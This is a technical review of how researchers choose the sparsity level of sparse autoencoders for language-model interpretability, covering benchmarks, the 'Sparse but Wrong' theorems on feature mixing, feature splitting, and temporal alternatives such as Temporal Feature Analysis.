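Both teams knew that a lower curve wasn't the real goal. Gao and colleagues described an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents and K = 1, which gives every possible activation its own latent. It reconstructs perfectly but shows nothing about how the activations are structured. The plots can also favour the wrong SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from a toy model's true features, and it scored worse than one with incorrect latents.

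### What later work uses instead

Researchers still plot reconstruction against sparsity, but newer evaluations also test how useful the latents are. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored over 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, with L0 ranging from 20 to 1,000. They call the sparsity–reconstruction curve necessary but not sufficient. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several levels of detail at once, had worse curves than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on several tests of whether latents separate concepts cleanly.

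Some of the newer tests also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of them by repeating each with different random seeds, tracking scores during training and, where possible, comparing scores with the truth on synthetic data. Two tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed. Both switch off selected latents and measure how a classifier's accuracy changes. With 500 latents switched off, both gave SAEs worse scores the longer the SAEs trained. The most reliable test was sae-probes, which measures how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept on 113 datasets, but even it was poor at separating close variants of one type of SAE.

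With a synthetic benchmark such as SynthSAEBench, an evaluator can directly compare each latent's direction and firing with those of the true features. This comparison is not possible for a real language model.

### No measurement picks out one level

A trainer might hope to read the true L0 off the reconstruction error, as a bend in the curve where further latents stop helping. Gao and colleagues found no such bend. For SAEs on GPT-4 with n latents, of which k are active, they found that the error follows

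L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

as long as k stays well below the number of dimensions. For a million latents, this gives an error of 0.36 at K = 32, 0.31 at K = 64 and 0.28 at K = 128. Each doubling of K reduces the error by about 12%. A smooth formula could hide a slight bend in the data, but a sharp one would have made the fit poor. To pick a point on such a curve, the trainer needs some further criterion, such as minimum description length, which prefers the code that takes the fewest bits to write down.

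A user may even be able to postpone the choice until after training. Gao and colleagues took trained TopK SAEs and changed K. As they raised K above its training value, reconstruction improved slightly, then became much worse. They prevented this by training on two losses, one at K and one at 4K with an eighth of the weight. The resulting SAE reconstructed well across the whole range of levels, though slightly less well at K than an ordinary TopK SAE. A user could then keep ten latents per token for a quick reading and a hundred for a detailed one. But the experiment measured only reconstruction, so it doesn't show that the ten strongest latents each match a feature.

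### Coarse and fine descriptions

A text can be "about science", "about chemistry" or "about the element cobalt", and all three descriptions can be correct. Similarly, when researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. They call this feature splitting. In Anthropic's 2023 work, for example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three, with one firing on letters, another on digits and another on encoded text.

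In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any SAE finds a canonical set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller SAE is complete. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. On GPT-2 small, 657 latents of an SAE with 1,536 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Other latents were nearly identical in the two SAEs, and one pair had a cosine similarity of 0.99. These results fit the view that the level of detail is a choice, since the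 smaller SAE omits some concepts and keeps others intact.

To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. It described each direction as a combination of about four parts out of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein was split into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than the test of completeness, because the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Also, a latent for Einstein may point partly towards "scientist" simply because the model stores related concepts in similar directions.

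Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, represents a blue square with two active latents, an L0 of 2. An SAE with nine latents, one per combination, needs only one, an L0 of 1. Both reconstruct every coloured shape exactly. The number of active latents therefore depends on what each latent represents as well as on the activation, so no single L0 is right for both dictionaries.

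Two objections limit how far this supports a free choice of L0. If the network stores colour and shape separately, only the six-latent dictionary matches its features, rather than the nine-latent one. Leask and colleagues regard latents that combine the two as an undesirable effect of the sparsity penalty. Their experiments also varied dictionary size rather than sparsity, with L0 staying between 35 and 44 across eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents. They advise users to choose the dictionary size that suits the task, but each size could still have one correct L0. They also leave open whether canonical units exist and could be found by another method.

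### Users have different needs

If the sparsity level is a free choice, the best level should depend on what the SAE is used for. The evaluations mostly support this.

| Aim | L0 that served it best | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that are easy to explain | low | Gao and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues |
| A latent that detects a given concept | intermediate | Gao and colleagues; Karvonen and colleagues |
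| Latents that each affect few of the model's possible next words | high, but well below the number of dimensions | Gao and colleagues |
| Changing one fact about a city without changing others | above 400 | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Accurate reconstruction | high | Karvonen and colleagues |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Some of the differences between tasks may come from poor tests. An L0 above 400 scored best on two tests, and Chanin found one of them, targeted probe perturbation, unfit for use. The other, the city test in the table, gave nearly the same overall score each time Chanin repeated it, so its result is harder to dismiss. However, nobody can check this test against known features, because it requires a real language model.

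The best sparsity level can differ even within one task. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) used SAEs to estimate causal effects where an experiment is impossible. For example, an analyst might ask whether the type of media coverage a bill receives changes how many legislators vote for it. The bill's subject may be a confounder, influencing both the coverage and the votes. The analyst can adjust for this by comparing only bills with similar texts. Zhong and colleagues judged similarity with a TopK SAE, using only the latents that predicted which texts had received the treatment (here, the type of coverage).

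Zhong and colleagues took 62,007 European Union legal texts, used five subject labels as the confounders, and simulated treatments and outcomes so that the true effect was known to be 2. They compared K = 8, 16, 32 and 64 in an SAE with 128 latents. Sparser codes generally gave a smaller estimation error and let the analyst keep more of the texts. Less sparse codes gave better coverage, meaning more of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. They suggest that practitioners decide which measure matters most and set K accordingly.

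The trade-off makes sense because two texts are less likely to match on every selected latent when more latents are active. At K = 32, matching kept only 0.42% of the treated texts. Having fewer texts generally widens the confidence intervals, and wider intervals contain the true effect more often. The better coverage at high K may therefore come partly from having less data.

The study provides limited evidence about language models. Its SAEs were trained on one vector per document instead of one activation per token, and at K = 64 half of all latents were active, which is hardly sparse. Like most of the tests in the table, it also measured usefulness, and an SAE whose latents mix several features could still be good at finding similar documents. Different needs are a good reason to offer SAEs at several sparsity levels, but they don't show that each level describes the network correctly.

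### What would refute the view

If every low L0 is valid, lowering L0 must remove detail without corrupting the remaining latents. Suppose a network represents a token about French poetry with perpendicular features for "France" and "poetry". A sparser SAE might lose its "poetry" latent but keep a "France" latent that points exactly along the "France" feature. Its description of the token would be incomplete but accurate. A single "French poetry" latent would also be accurate if it fired only when both features were present. But a "France" latent that tilted towards "poetry" would be corrupted. When it fired on a token about French tax law, the SAE would add some of the "poetry" feature to an activation that contains none.

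Testing this view requires data with known features. An experimenter can train SAEs at several L0 values and compare each latent with the feature it matches best. The view holds if lower settings recover fewer features but the recovered directions stay the same. It fails if the remaining latents pick up parts of other features that often occur with their own, and still fire when those other features are absent, because the dictionary is then wrong and not just coarser.

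Feature absorption in real language models already gives some reason to doubt that the sparsity level is a free choice. A latent for words starting with S may fire on 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents have taken over those words. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. A defender of free choice can reply that the specific latents still carry the missing information, which is hard to disprove without a list of the model's true features. Tilted latents in synthetic data would be harder to explain away. One clear case of tilting would disprove the claim that every low L0 is valid, but it would matter in practice only if tilting also occurred at the L0 values that people use when training sparse autoencoders on language models.

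## The view that each model has one correct sparsity level

In *Sparse but Wrong* (posted in 2025, published at ICML in 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE learns a network's features correctly only if its L0 matches the true L0. If L0 is too low, they say, the SAE leaves out some features, and its remaining latents tilt towards features they should not contain. This second effect would refute the free-choice view. The evidence comes mainly from synthetic data with known features and from two theorems.

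### Fifty known features

The synthetic activations have 100 coordinates and contain 50 features with mutually perpendicular directions. Each activation is the sum of the active features' directions, scaled by their strengths. The most common feature fires on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. Random correlations make some pairs fire together more often than chance, and others less often. On average, 11 features are active. (Frequencies that fall in a straight line between those two values add up to only 9.9, so the actual ones were probably slightly higher.)

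Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on 15 million of these activations. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. With L0 at 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for common features were affected most. With L0 at 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. The feature directions did not overlap, and the SAE had one latent for each feature, so neither superposition nor a shortage of latents can explain the failures.

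*Natural representation of composite data with replicated autoencoders* (2019) also found that sparsity could be too weak or too strong to recover the basic features of its data. Too much sparsity made the dictionary wrong in the 50-feature model, but in the 2019 study it left the dictionary incomplete, as someone who considers the sparsity level a free choice would expect.

The damage at L0 = 18 needs a separate explanation. Suppose two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, never fire together, so one latent per input is enough, but the SAE may use two. It could learn the directions f₁ − ½f₂ and f₂ − ½f₁. Adding half of the second direction to the first gives ¾f₁, which can be scaled up to rebuild f₁ exactly, and f₂ can be rebuilt the same way. The reconstruction error is zero, as it would be with the correct dictionary, so training on that error does not favor the correct one. If the SAE could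 use only one latent per input, these directions could not rebuild either feature exactly.

### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

To see why training at L0 = 5 produced mixtures, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a ground-truth SAE by hand, using the true features as its encoder and decoder. They limited it to an average of five latents per input and measured its squared error on 100,000 activations. The error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with incorrect latents.

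The ground-truth SAE leaves out six active features per input on average, and each omission adds the square of that feature's strength to the error. The trained SAE can also use only five latents, but their directions include parts of features that tend to be active at the same time, so they make up for some of what is missing. The comparison slightly favours the trained SAE because the ground-truth SAE has no constant offset. Adding one equal to the average of what it leaves out would lower its error to roughly 4.2, still much higher than 2.73.

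This is a serious problem for plots of reconstruction error against L0, because in this model the trained SAE has lower error than the correct SAE at every L0 below 11. This holds even at L0 = 1 and L0 = 2, where the trained SAE's latents hardly resemble the true features. A researcher who invented a training method that always found the true features could therefore see it score worse than existing methods and abandon it.

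The objection is strongest for SAEs with an L0 below the true one. At an L0 of 11 or above, the ground-truth SAE can reconstruct everything, so a wrong dictionary can match its error but not get a lower one. The experiment also doesn't show that any published ranking of SAE designs is wrong, since a design can also reach a lower error by finding better features.

A larger experiment does show that ranking SAE designs by reconstruction can put them in the wrong order. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, their synthetic model with 16,384 features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before selecting the next, had the best reconstruction but matched the known features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best despite poor reconstruction. When the researchers increased the overlap between feature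 directions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed even better, but their latents matched the features less well.

### Starting too low and starting too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training on the 50-feature data. They started one SAE at an L0 of 2 and another at 20, moved both steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, and kept them there for the last 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

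The likely reason is that training produces mixed latents when L0 is too low, because they reduce the error. Once formed, they seem to be a local minimum, where any small change increases the error even though a very different dictionary would be better. When L0 is too high, the correct dictionary already has no error, so training doesn't move the latents away from it. Lowering L0 then rules out the wrong dictionaries that depended on extra latents.

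The SAE that started at an L0 of 2 spent only a sixth of its training at the correct level, so it might have recovered with more time. Even so, the result suggests that a trainer who is unsure of the right L0 should start too high rather than too low.

### A proof with two features

The first theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* concerns two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂. In the paper's worked example, both have strength 1 when active. Only f₁ is active on 40% of inputs, both are active on 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%, so the true L0 is 1.2. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. It projects the activation onto each latent's direction and reconstructs the activation from the larger projection.

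With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs f₁ perfectly when f₁ is active alone. When both features are active, the SAE has to drop one, which gives a squared error of 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.4.

Now leave the second latent at f₂ and tilt the first to 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, rescaled to length one. The error on inputs with f₁ alone rises from 0 to 0.308, but the error on inputs with both features falls from 1 to 0.077. The expected loss is

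0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154

which is less than half the loss of the correct dictionary. The best possible tilt, with weights of about 0.62 and 0.38, lowers it only slightly further, to 0.153.

This proves that the correct dictionary doesn't minimise the loss, but the tilted one doesn't either. Pointing the second latent along f₂ is useless, because f₂ never fires alone. The optimum has one correct latent, along f₁, and one composite, along f₁ + f₂. Every input then lies exactly along one latent, so the loss is zero. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same incentive for colours and shapes that often occur together. The loss is exactly zero only if the two features fire with equal strength. If their strengths varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.15, the composite dictionary would have a loss of about 0.009, still far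 below the correct dictionary's 0.34.

A defender of free choice can accept this composite as coarse but accurate, like a latent for French poetry, only if f₂ never fires alone. If f₂ fires alone on 10% of inputs, leaving 10% with neither feature active, two latents have to cover three kinds of input.

| Directions of the two latents | Loss if f₂ never fires alone | Loss if f₂ fires alone on 10% of inputs |
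|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ (correct) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, and f₂ | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| f₁, and f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 0.05 |
| f₁, and 0.66f₁ + 0.75f₂ | 0.003 | 0.047 |

The last dictionary is now the best one. Its second latent also fires when f₂ occurs alone, and the SAE then adds f₁ with strength 0.50 to an activation that contains no f₁. This is an error about what the network represents. In this model, an L0 that is too low can therefore produce either harmless composites or corrupted latents, depending on how often the features occur separately.

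### The general theorem

The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features, with one latent for each. The SAE again has no constant offsets and keeps the K largest projections. The theorem requires that on some inputs the SAE keeps latent i and drops latent j even though feature j is active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes this problem in TopK SAEs, where a latent can stop firing because other latents rank higher, even if the evidence for it remains.

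The proof starts from the correct dictionary and tilts only latent i, from fᵢ to fᵢ + εfⱼ, rescaled to length one. If features i and j have strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, the error in the plane they span is as follows.

| What happens on the input | Squared error after a tilt of ε |
|---|---|
| SAE keeps i and drops j, though feature j is active | (mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²) |
| SAE keeps both i and j | ε²(mᵢ² + mⱼ²) / (1 + ε²) |
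| SAE keeps i, and feature j is inactive | ε²mᵢ² / (1 + ε²) |
| SAE does not keep i | the same as before |

With both strengths at 1 and ε = 0.1, the tilt reduces the error by 0.198 on inputs where the SAE drops feature j. It increases the error by 0.020 where the SAE keeps both latents and by 0.010 where feature j is inactive. For small tilts, the benefit is proportional to ε, while the costs are proportional to ε², so a sufficiently small tilt always reduces the expected loss. The slope of that loss at ε = 0 is

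−2 P(A) E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

where A is the event that the SAE keeps i and drops an active feature j. Both strengths are positive, so the slope is negative. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it even if training starts there.

The theorem gives the direction of this pressure but doesn't say how far the latents will move. If all strengths are 1, let a be the probability of A, b the probability that the SAE keeps both latents, and c the probability that it keeps i while feature j is inactive. A tilt then changes the expected loss by

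[−2aε + (2b + c)ε²] / (1 + ε²)

which is lowest at a tilt of about a/(2b + c) when a is small. If the SAE rarely drops feature j, the nearest minimum is very close to the correct dictionary, although a distant dictionary with composites may have a lower loss.

The theorem also doesn't match the experiments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that for features that tend not to occur together, the loss falls when ε is negative, which would agree with the negative mixing they saw in a five-feature model. But the proof doesn't allow this, because mᵢmⱼ is positive whenever A occurs. It predicts positive mixing for every pair it covers, including uncorrelated features, for which the experiment found none.

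A trained SAE has a constant offset, which may explain the difference. It can use the offset to supply the average amount of whatever it leaves out, so its latents only need to correct for departures from that average. These departures have the same sign as the correlation. The theorem is good evidence that too low an L0 causes mixing, but it doesn't fully explain the mixing in the trained SAEs.

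### An average is not a maximum

The theorem's condition holds whenever some inputs have more than K active features, which can happen even if K equals the true L0. Take five independent features that each fire with probability 0.4. The average number active is 2, but the probability of more than two is

1 − 0.078 − 0.259 − 0.346 ≈ 0.317

so a strict TopK SAE with K = 2 has to drop at least one feature on about 32% of inputs. The table gives the resulting pressure for different values of K, assuming that all strengths are close to 1 and that the tilt doesn't change which latents the SAE keeps.

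| K | Inputs with more than K active features | Average number of features dropped per input | Best tilt towards one other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

No single K is exactly right for every input. When K equals the true average number of active features, a strict TopK SAE drops about a fifth of all active features, and its latents are under considerable pressure to mix features. Raising K to 4 almost removes that pressure, but most inputs have fewer than four active features, and the spare latents permit wrong dictionaries like the tilted pair f₁ − ½f₂ and f₂ − ½f₁.

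BatchTopK mostly avoids the problem because it fixes only the average over a batch. In a batch of 500 inputs, the average number of active features will usually be within about 0.05 of 2. With K = 2, the SAE has to drop only about 0.02 features per input, a twentieth of the figure for strict TopK. This is consistent with the 50-feature experiment, where a BatchTopK SAE recovered the features exactly at L0 = 11.

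Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test strict TopK SAEs but expect their results to apply to them, since strict TopK is so similar to the method they tested. Their general warning about low L0 probably does apply, but their advice to match the true average does not, because strict TopK can't use fewer latents on simple inputs and more on complex ones. *SoftSAE* (2026) rejects a fixed K for this reason and proposes an SAE that learns how many latents to use for each input.

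Theorems about when a dictionary is unique also depend on a maximum. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) and in later work by Garfinkle and Hillar, k is the maximum number of nonzero entries in any code. For five features with at most two active, the 2011 theorem guarantees that 200 suitably chosen codes determine the dictionary, if its directions meet a condition on how they combine. With k = 2, this guarantee wouldn't apply to the independent features above, because 32% of inputs have more than two active features.

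### Whether a true L0 exists

The true L0 is well defined in synthetic data, but claiming one for a language model requires showing that the model has a definite set of features to count. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue most directly that it does in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds every activation exactly from at most K of M features, that all combinations of K features occur with sufficiently varied strengths, and that the feature directions are distinct enough for the codes to be recoverable.

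Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same kind can describe every activation with fewer than K active features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K active features. If the assumptions hold, K is a property of the network rather than a choice. But K is again a maximum, so a trainer who knew it still wouldn't know what average to use with BatchTopK. In simulations, Peng and colleagues also found some flexibility in the choice of sparsity, which is a weaker result than finding one exact level.

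They tested the theory on two models that convert texts into vectors. About 70% of the features found by SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all the larger SAEs they trained, up to 131,072 latents. So many features probably wouldn't persist if they were artifacts of individual SAEs. But people might disagree about whether to count the other 30%, and a latent that persists could still represent a mixture of features.

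The correct L0 also depends on the size of the SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. They reasoned that these SAEs should learn the 25 most common features, an average of 7.6 of which are active per input, so they took 7.6 as the true L0 for that size. Latents were cleanest near 7.6, although they still contained parts of the rarer features. If SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, as they believe, then the correct level would depend on the SAE's size and training texts rather than on the model alone, even though the model's own true L0 stayed the same.

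Hierarchies make it harder to count active features. In SynthSAEBench, 10,880 features form 128 trees in which a child can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". When a feature at the bottom of a tree fires, its three ancestors also fire, so together they add four to the count. But an SAE could give each feature a latent that points along the sum of that feature and its ancestors. Siblings exclude one another and a child's strength scales with its parent's, so one active latent per tree would come close to reconstructing the activation. This dictionary would have as many latents as one with a separate latent for each feature, but a much lower L0. The synthetic model's true L0 is 34 only because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the activations from separate parents and children.

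Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that real models store the levels separately. They predicted that a parent feature that disappears as SAEs get larger should return in even larger ones. On hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the two largest SAE sizes recovered every level best, and some parent features disappeared and then returned.

Graded features cause a different problem, because L0 depends on the cutoff for counting a feature as active, and nothing in the activations makes one cutoff correct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which activations on reasoning text have one stable direction, plus Gaussian variation spread evenly over many others. Suppose there are 100 of these other directions and the variation along each has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a cutoff of zero, all 100 count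 as active on every input. If values must exceed 0.1 in magnitude, an average of about 32 count as active, and with a cutoff of 0.2, about 5 do.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they studied only features that are single directions, so their results don't cover cases like weekdays, which may form a circle and might need one latent or two. They also didn't examine unbalanced correlations, and tested only a few layers of the language models they used. In those models, they suspect that one L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others, because BatchTopK applies the same threshold to all latents and there is no reason all features should need the same one.

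Even when the true L0 is known, choosing the right L0 may not be enough for an SAE to recover the true features. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, a range that includes the true L0. They considered 25 a good setting for most types of SAE, which fits the expectation that smaller SAEs need a lower L0. But no SAE recovered the features perfectly at any setting. In detecting when features were active, the best SAE reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97. Raising L0 made the latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but also made them fire more often when those features were absent. On data like this, the best L0 depends partly on which of these errors matters more to the user.

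## The view that assuming independence is the larger error

An SAE with the right average number of active latents still treats the tokens in a text as independent and ignores their order. In *Priors in Time* (ICLR 2026), Lubana and colleagues argue that this conflicts with how language models represent text. If topics persist from one token to the next, and late tokens carry more features than early ones, then no single L0 fits a whole text, and a better K won't repair the latents. They therefore change what the loss assumes about time rather than the sparsity level. They don't measure whether assuming independence does more harm than a wrong K.

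### What a sum over tokens implies

Because the sparsity penalty adds up over tokens, the corresponding prior is a product with one factor per token:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σₜ S(zₜ)) = Πₜ exp(−λ S(zₜ))

The codes are therefore independent over time. Every factor has the same λ and S, so the number of active latents has the same prior distribution at the 5th token as at the 500th.

A prior that treats tokens as independent can be very wrong about features that stay active over many tokens. Suppose a "courtroom" feature is active on 1% of tokens. Under independence, the probability that it is active on ten given tokens in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the feature instead has a 90% chance of staying active from one token to the next, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.004.

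TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty, so Lubana and colleagues write their limits as constraints that are also sums over tokens. For TopK, the constraint is Σₜ (L0 of token t − K)² = 0. For BatchTopK, they treat the whole text as one batch and convert the fixed average L0 into a fixed penalty per active latent. A fixed total makes the tokens slightly dependent, because a latent used on one token leaves one fewer for the rest, but the effect is tiny in a large batch. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let L0 vary between tokens, but their priors don't give late tokens a higher expected L0.

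### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. They took activations from the same position in many texts, scaled them to length one, averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs, and took the reciprocal. If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the result is k. In both models, this estimate rose steadily with position, but it stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text. They conclude that later activations contain more concepts.

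The higher estimated dimension at later positions is weak evidence that late tokens need a larger K, because it measures how varied the activations are across texts, not how many features are active on one token. Suppose every token has exactly one active feature and all feature directions are perpendicular. If the texts use 50 equally common features at position 5 and 100 at position 500, the estimated dimension rises from 50 to 100 while L0 stays at 1. We should also expect some increase in variety, because texts have had little chance to diverge after a few words. The result does contradict the assumption that codes have the same distribution at every position.

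A second test compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. If the distribution did not change over time, the similarity would depend only on the distance between the two tokens, but it also depended on their position in the text.

For each token, Lubana and colleagues found the combination of earlier activations that came closest to the current one. With 500 tokens of context, these combinations explained up to 80% of the variance. This is good evidence against independence, but even unrelated directions would explain some of the variance. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates, so 500 random directions would explain about 22% if the activations varied equally in every direction. The conference version plots a baseline of random directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so 500 activations from an unrelated text would be a stricter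 baseline, and they might explain a good deal too. The 80% also overstates how well earlier activations could predict the current one, because the calculation uses the current activation to find the best combination.

### A budget smaller than the local dimension

Lubana and colleagues argue that these correlations matter because they give the activations a shape. Their example is a conversation about what someone did on each day of the week. Such a shape can be described as a manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions. A manifold's dimension m at a point is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it, so m is 1 for a circle and 2 for the surface of a sphere.

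The paper's preprint includes a proof that if an SAE's budget K is too small for such a shape but the SAE still reconstructs the activations accurately, its support, meaning the set of active latents, must differ between some points in the same neighbourhood. While the support stays fixed, the decoder turns K numbers into a reconstruction, so the reconstructions can vary in at most K dimensions. They can't follow activations that vary in more than K dimensions, so the SAE can keep the error low only by switching to other latents.

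The preprint's main text states this for K ≤ m, but its appendix proves it only for K < m, and it isn't always true when K = m. For example, activations that all lie along one feature's direction, with strengths between 1 and 2, form a line segment, so m = 1. A single latent reconstructs all of them exactly with no switching. Whether the claim holds at K = m can therefore depend on whether the manifold is curved.

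A circle is curved, so an SAE with K = 1 has to switch latents to follow it all the way round. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE has n latents with evenly spaced directions. If an activation is at an angle φ from the nearest direction d, its reconstruction is (cos φ)d and its squared error is sin²φ. The angle is largest halfway between two neighbouring directions, where φ = π/n, so the worst squared error is sin²(π/n).

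| Latents | Arc covered by each latent | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.4° | 0.188 | 0.064 |
| 14 | 25.7° | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| 28 | 12.9° | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 56 | 6.4° | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Going from 7 latents to 28 divides the worst reconstruction error by 15, but it also cuts the circle into 28 pieces instead of 7. Two activations one degree apart on either side of a boundary share no active latent, so their codes have a cosine similarity of 0, while two activations 12° apart within one piece have a similarity of 1. Anyone who looked only at the codes would see 28 unrelated categories. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this effect partly explains feature splitting in real SAEs.

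A larger K solves the problem here. With K = 2 and four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, the SAE reconstructs every point exactly. The support still changes four times in one full turn, but only where a latent has already fallen to zero, so nearby activations always have similar codes. The proof of the proposition concerns a sparsity budget that is too small for the data and does not involve time or independence, so it supports the warnings about low L0 at least as much as the case against independence. The proposition is relevant to time only if context raises the local dimension. The main evidence for that is the estimate of dimension across texts, which can rise without any change in L0.

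The circle can still be recovered from the 28 pieces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of capturing a manifold. One is a fixed group of latents whose span contains it, like the four latents above. The other is a set of landmarks, which are points sampled from the manifold whose neighbour relations reproduce its shape. An ordinary SAE treats concepts as directions rather than points, but a researcher could use its 28 directions in much the same way. Neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so comparing the dictionary's directions instead of the codes would reveal the circle. Engels and colleagues found their weekday circles by grouping latents with similar directions.

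### What each type of SAE assumes about shape

The shapes an SAE can represent depend on its encoder as well as on K. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues argue that each type of encoder builds in a different assumption about how concepts are arranged, and that an SAE may entirely miss concepts that don't fit that assumption.

ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that features are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the activations that contain a feature from those that don't. They make this assumption because a latent in the encoder becomes active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates passes a threshold.

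TopK SAEs assume that features differ in angle. Ignoring constant offsets, doubling an activation doubles every latent, so the K largest stay the same. Suppose one concept appears as a vector of length 1 and another as a vector of length 3 in the same direction. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 would fire only for the second, but a TopK SAE would activate the same latents for both.

TopK also assumes that all concepts have the same intrinsic dimension, because every activation gets K latents whether it lies on a line or in a ten-dimensional region. Like the assumption that L0 is fixed over time, this gives simple and complex activations the same number of latents. JumpReLU doesn't make this assumption, so the mismatch is a reason to change the type of SAE before concluding that sparse codes can't represent the data.

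### Separating old information from new

To replace the assumption of independence, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis. (The conference version of their paper calls it a Temporal SAE, but another method has almost the same name.) It splits each activation into two parts that share one dictionary:

xₜ = D z_p,t + D z_n,t

The predictable code z_p is a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens. An attention layer sets the weights by comparing the current activation with each earlier one. The method then subtracts D z_p from the activation and passes the remainder to an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder, which produces the novel code z_n. In a story about a trial, z_p could represent the courtroom setting and z_n the current word, "gavel".

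The sparsity requirement and the independence assumption apply only to the novel code, so the complete codes can be correlated over time. The name "predictable" is slightly too strong, because that part is not forecast from earlier tokens alone. The current activation also helps set the attention weights.

Lubana and colleagues trained a Temporal Feature Analysis model and three ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained all the SAEs from scratch because existing ones gave very inconsistent results. The methods reconstructed the activations about equally well. On stories, the normalised error was 0.139 for Temporal Feature Analysis and 0.152 for BatchTopK. On web text both had an error of 0.139, and on computer code BatchTopK was slightly better, with an error of 0.149 compared with 0.152. A version that used only the predictable part had errors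 of 0.34 to 0.38, so context alone is not enough to reconstruct the activations as accurately.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the SAEs, because nothing limits the L0 of the predictable code. That code drew on about 2,000 latents, while the novel code mostly used the other 8,000 or so. Lubana and colleagues reply that the predictable codes are simple in another sense, because their effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary) was only 20 to 30, compared with 390 to 410 for the novel codes. Low effective rank is a reasonable mathematical alternative to sparsity, but SAEs are attractive because a person can read an activation as a short list of concepts, and the predictable code is far too long for that.

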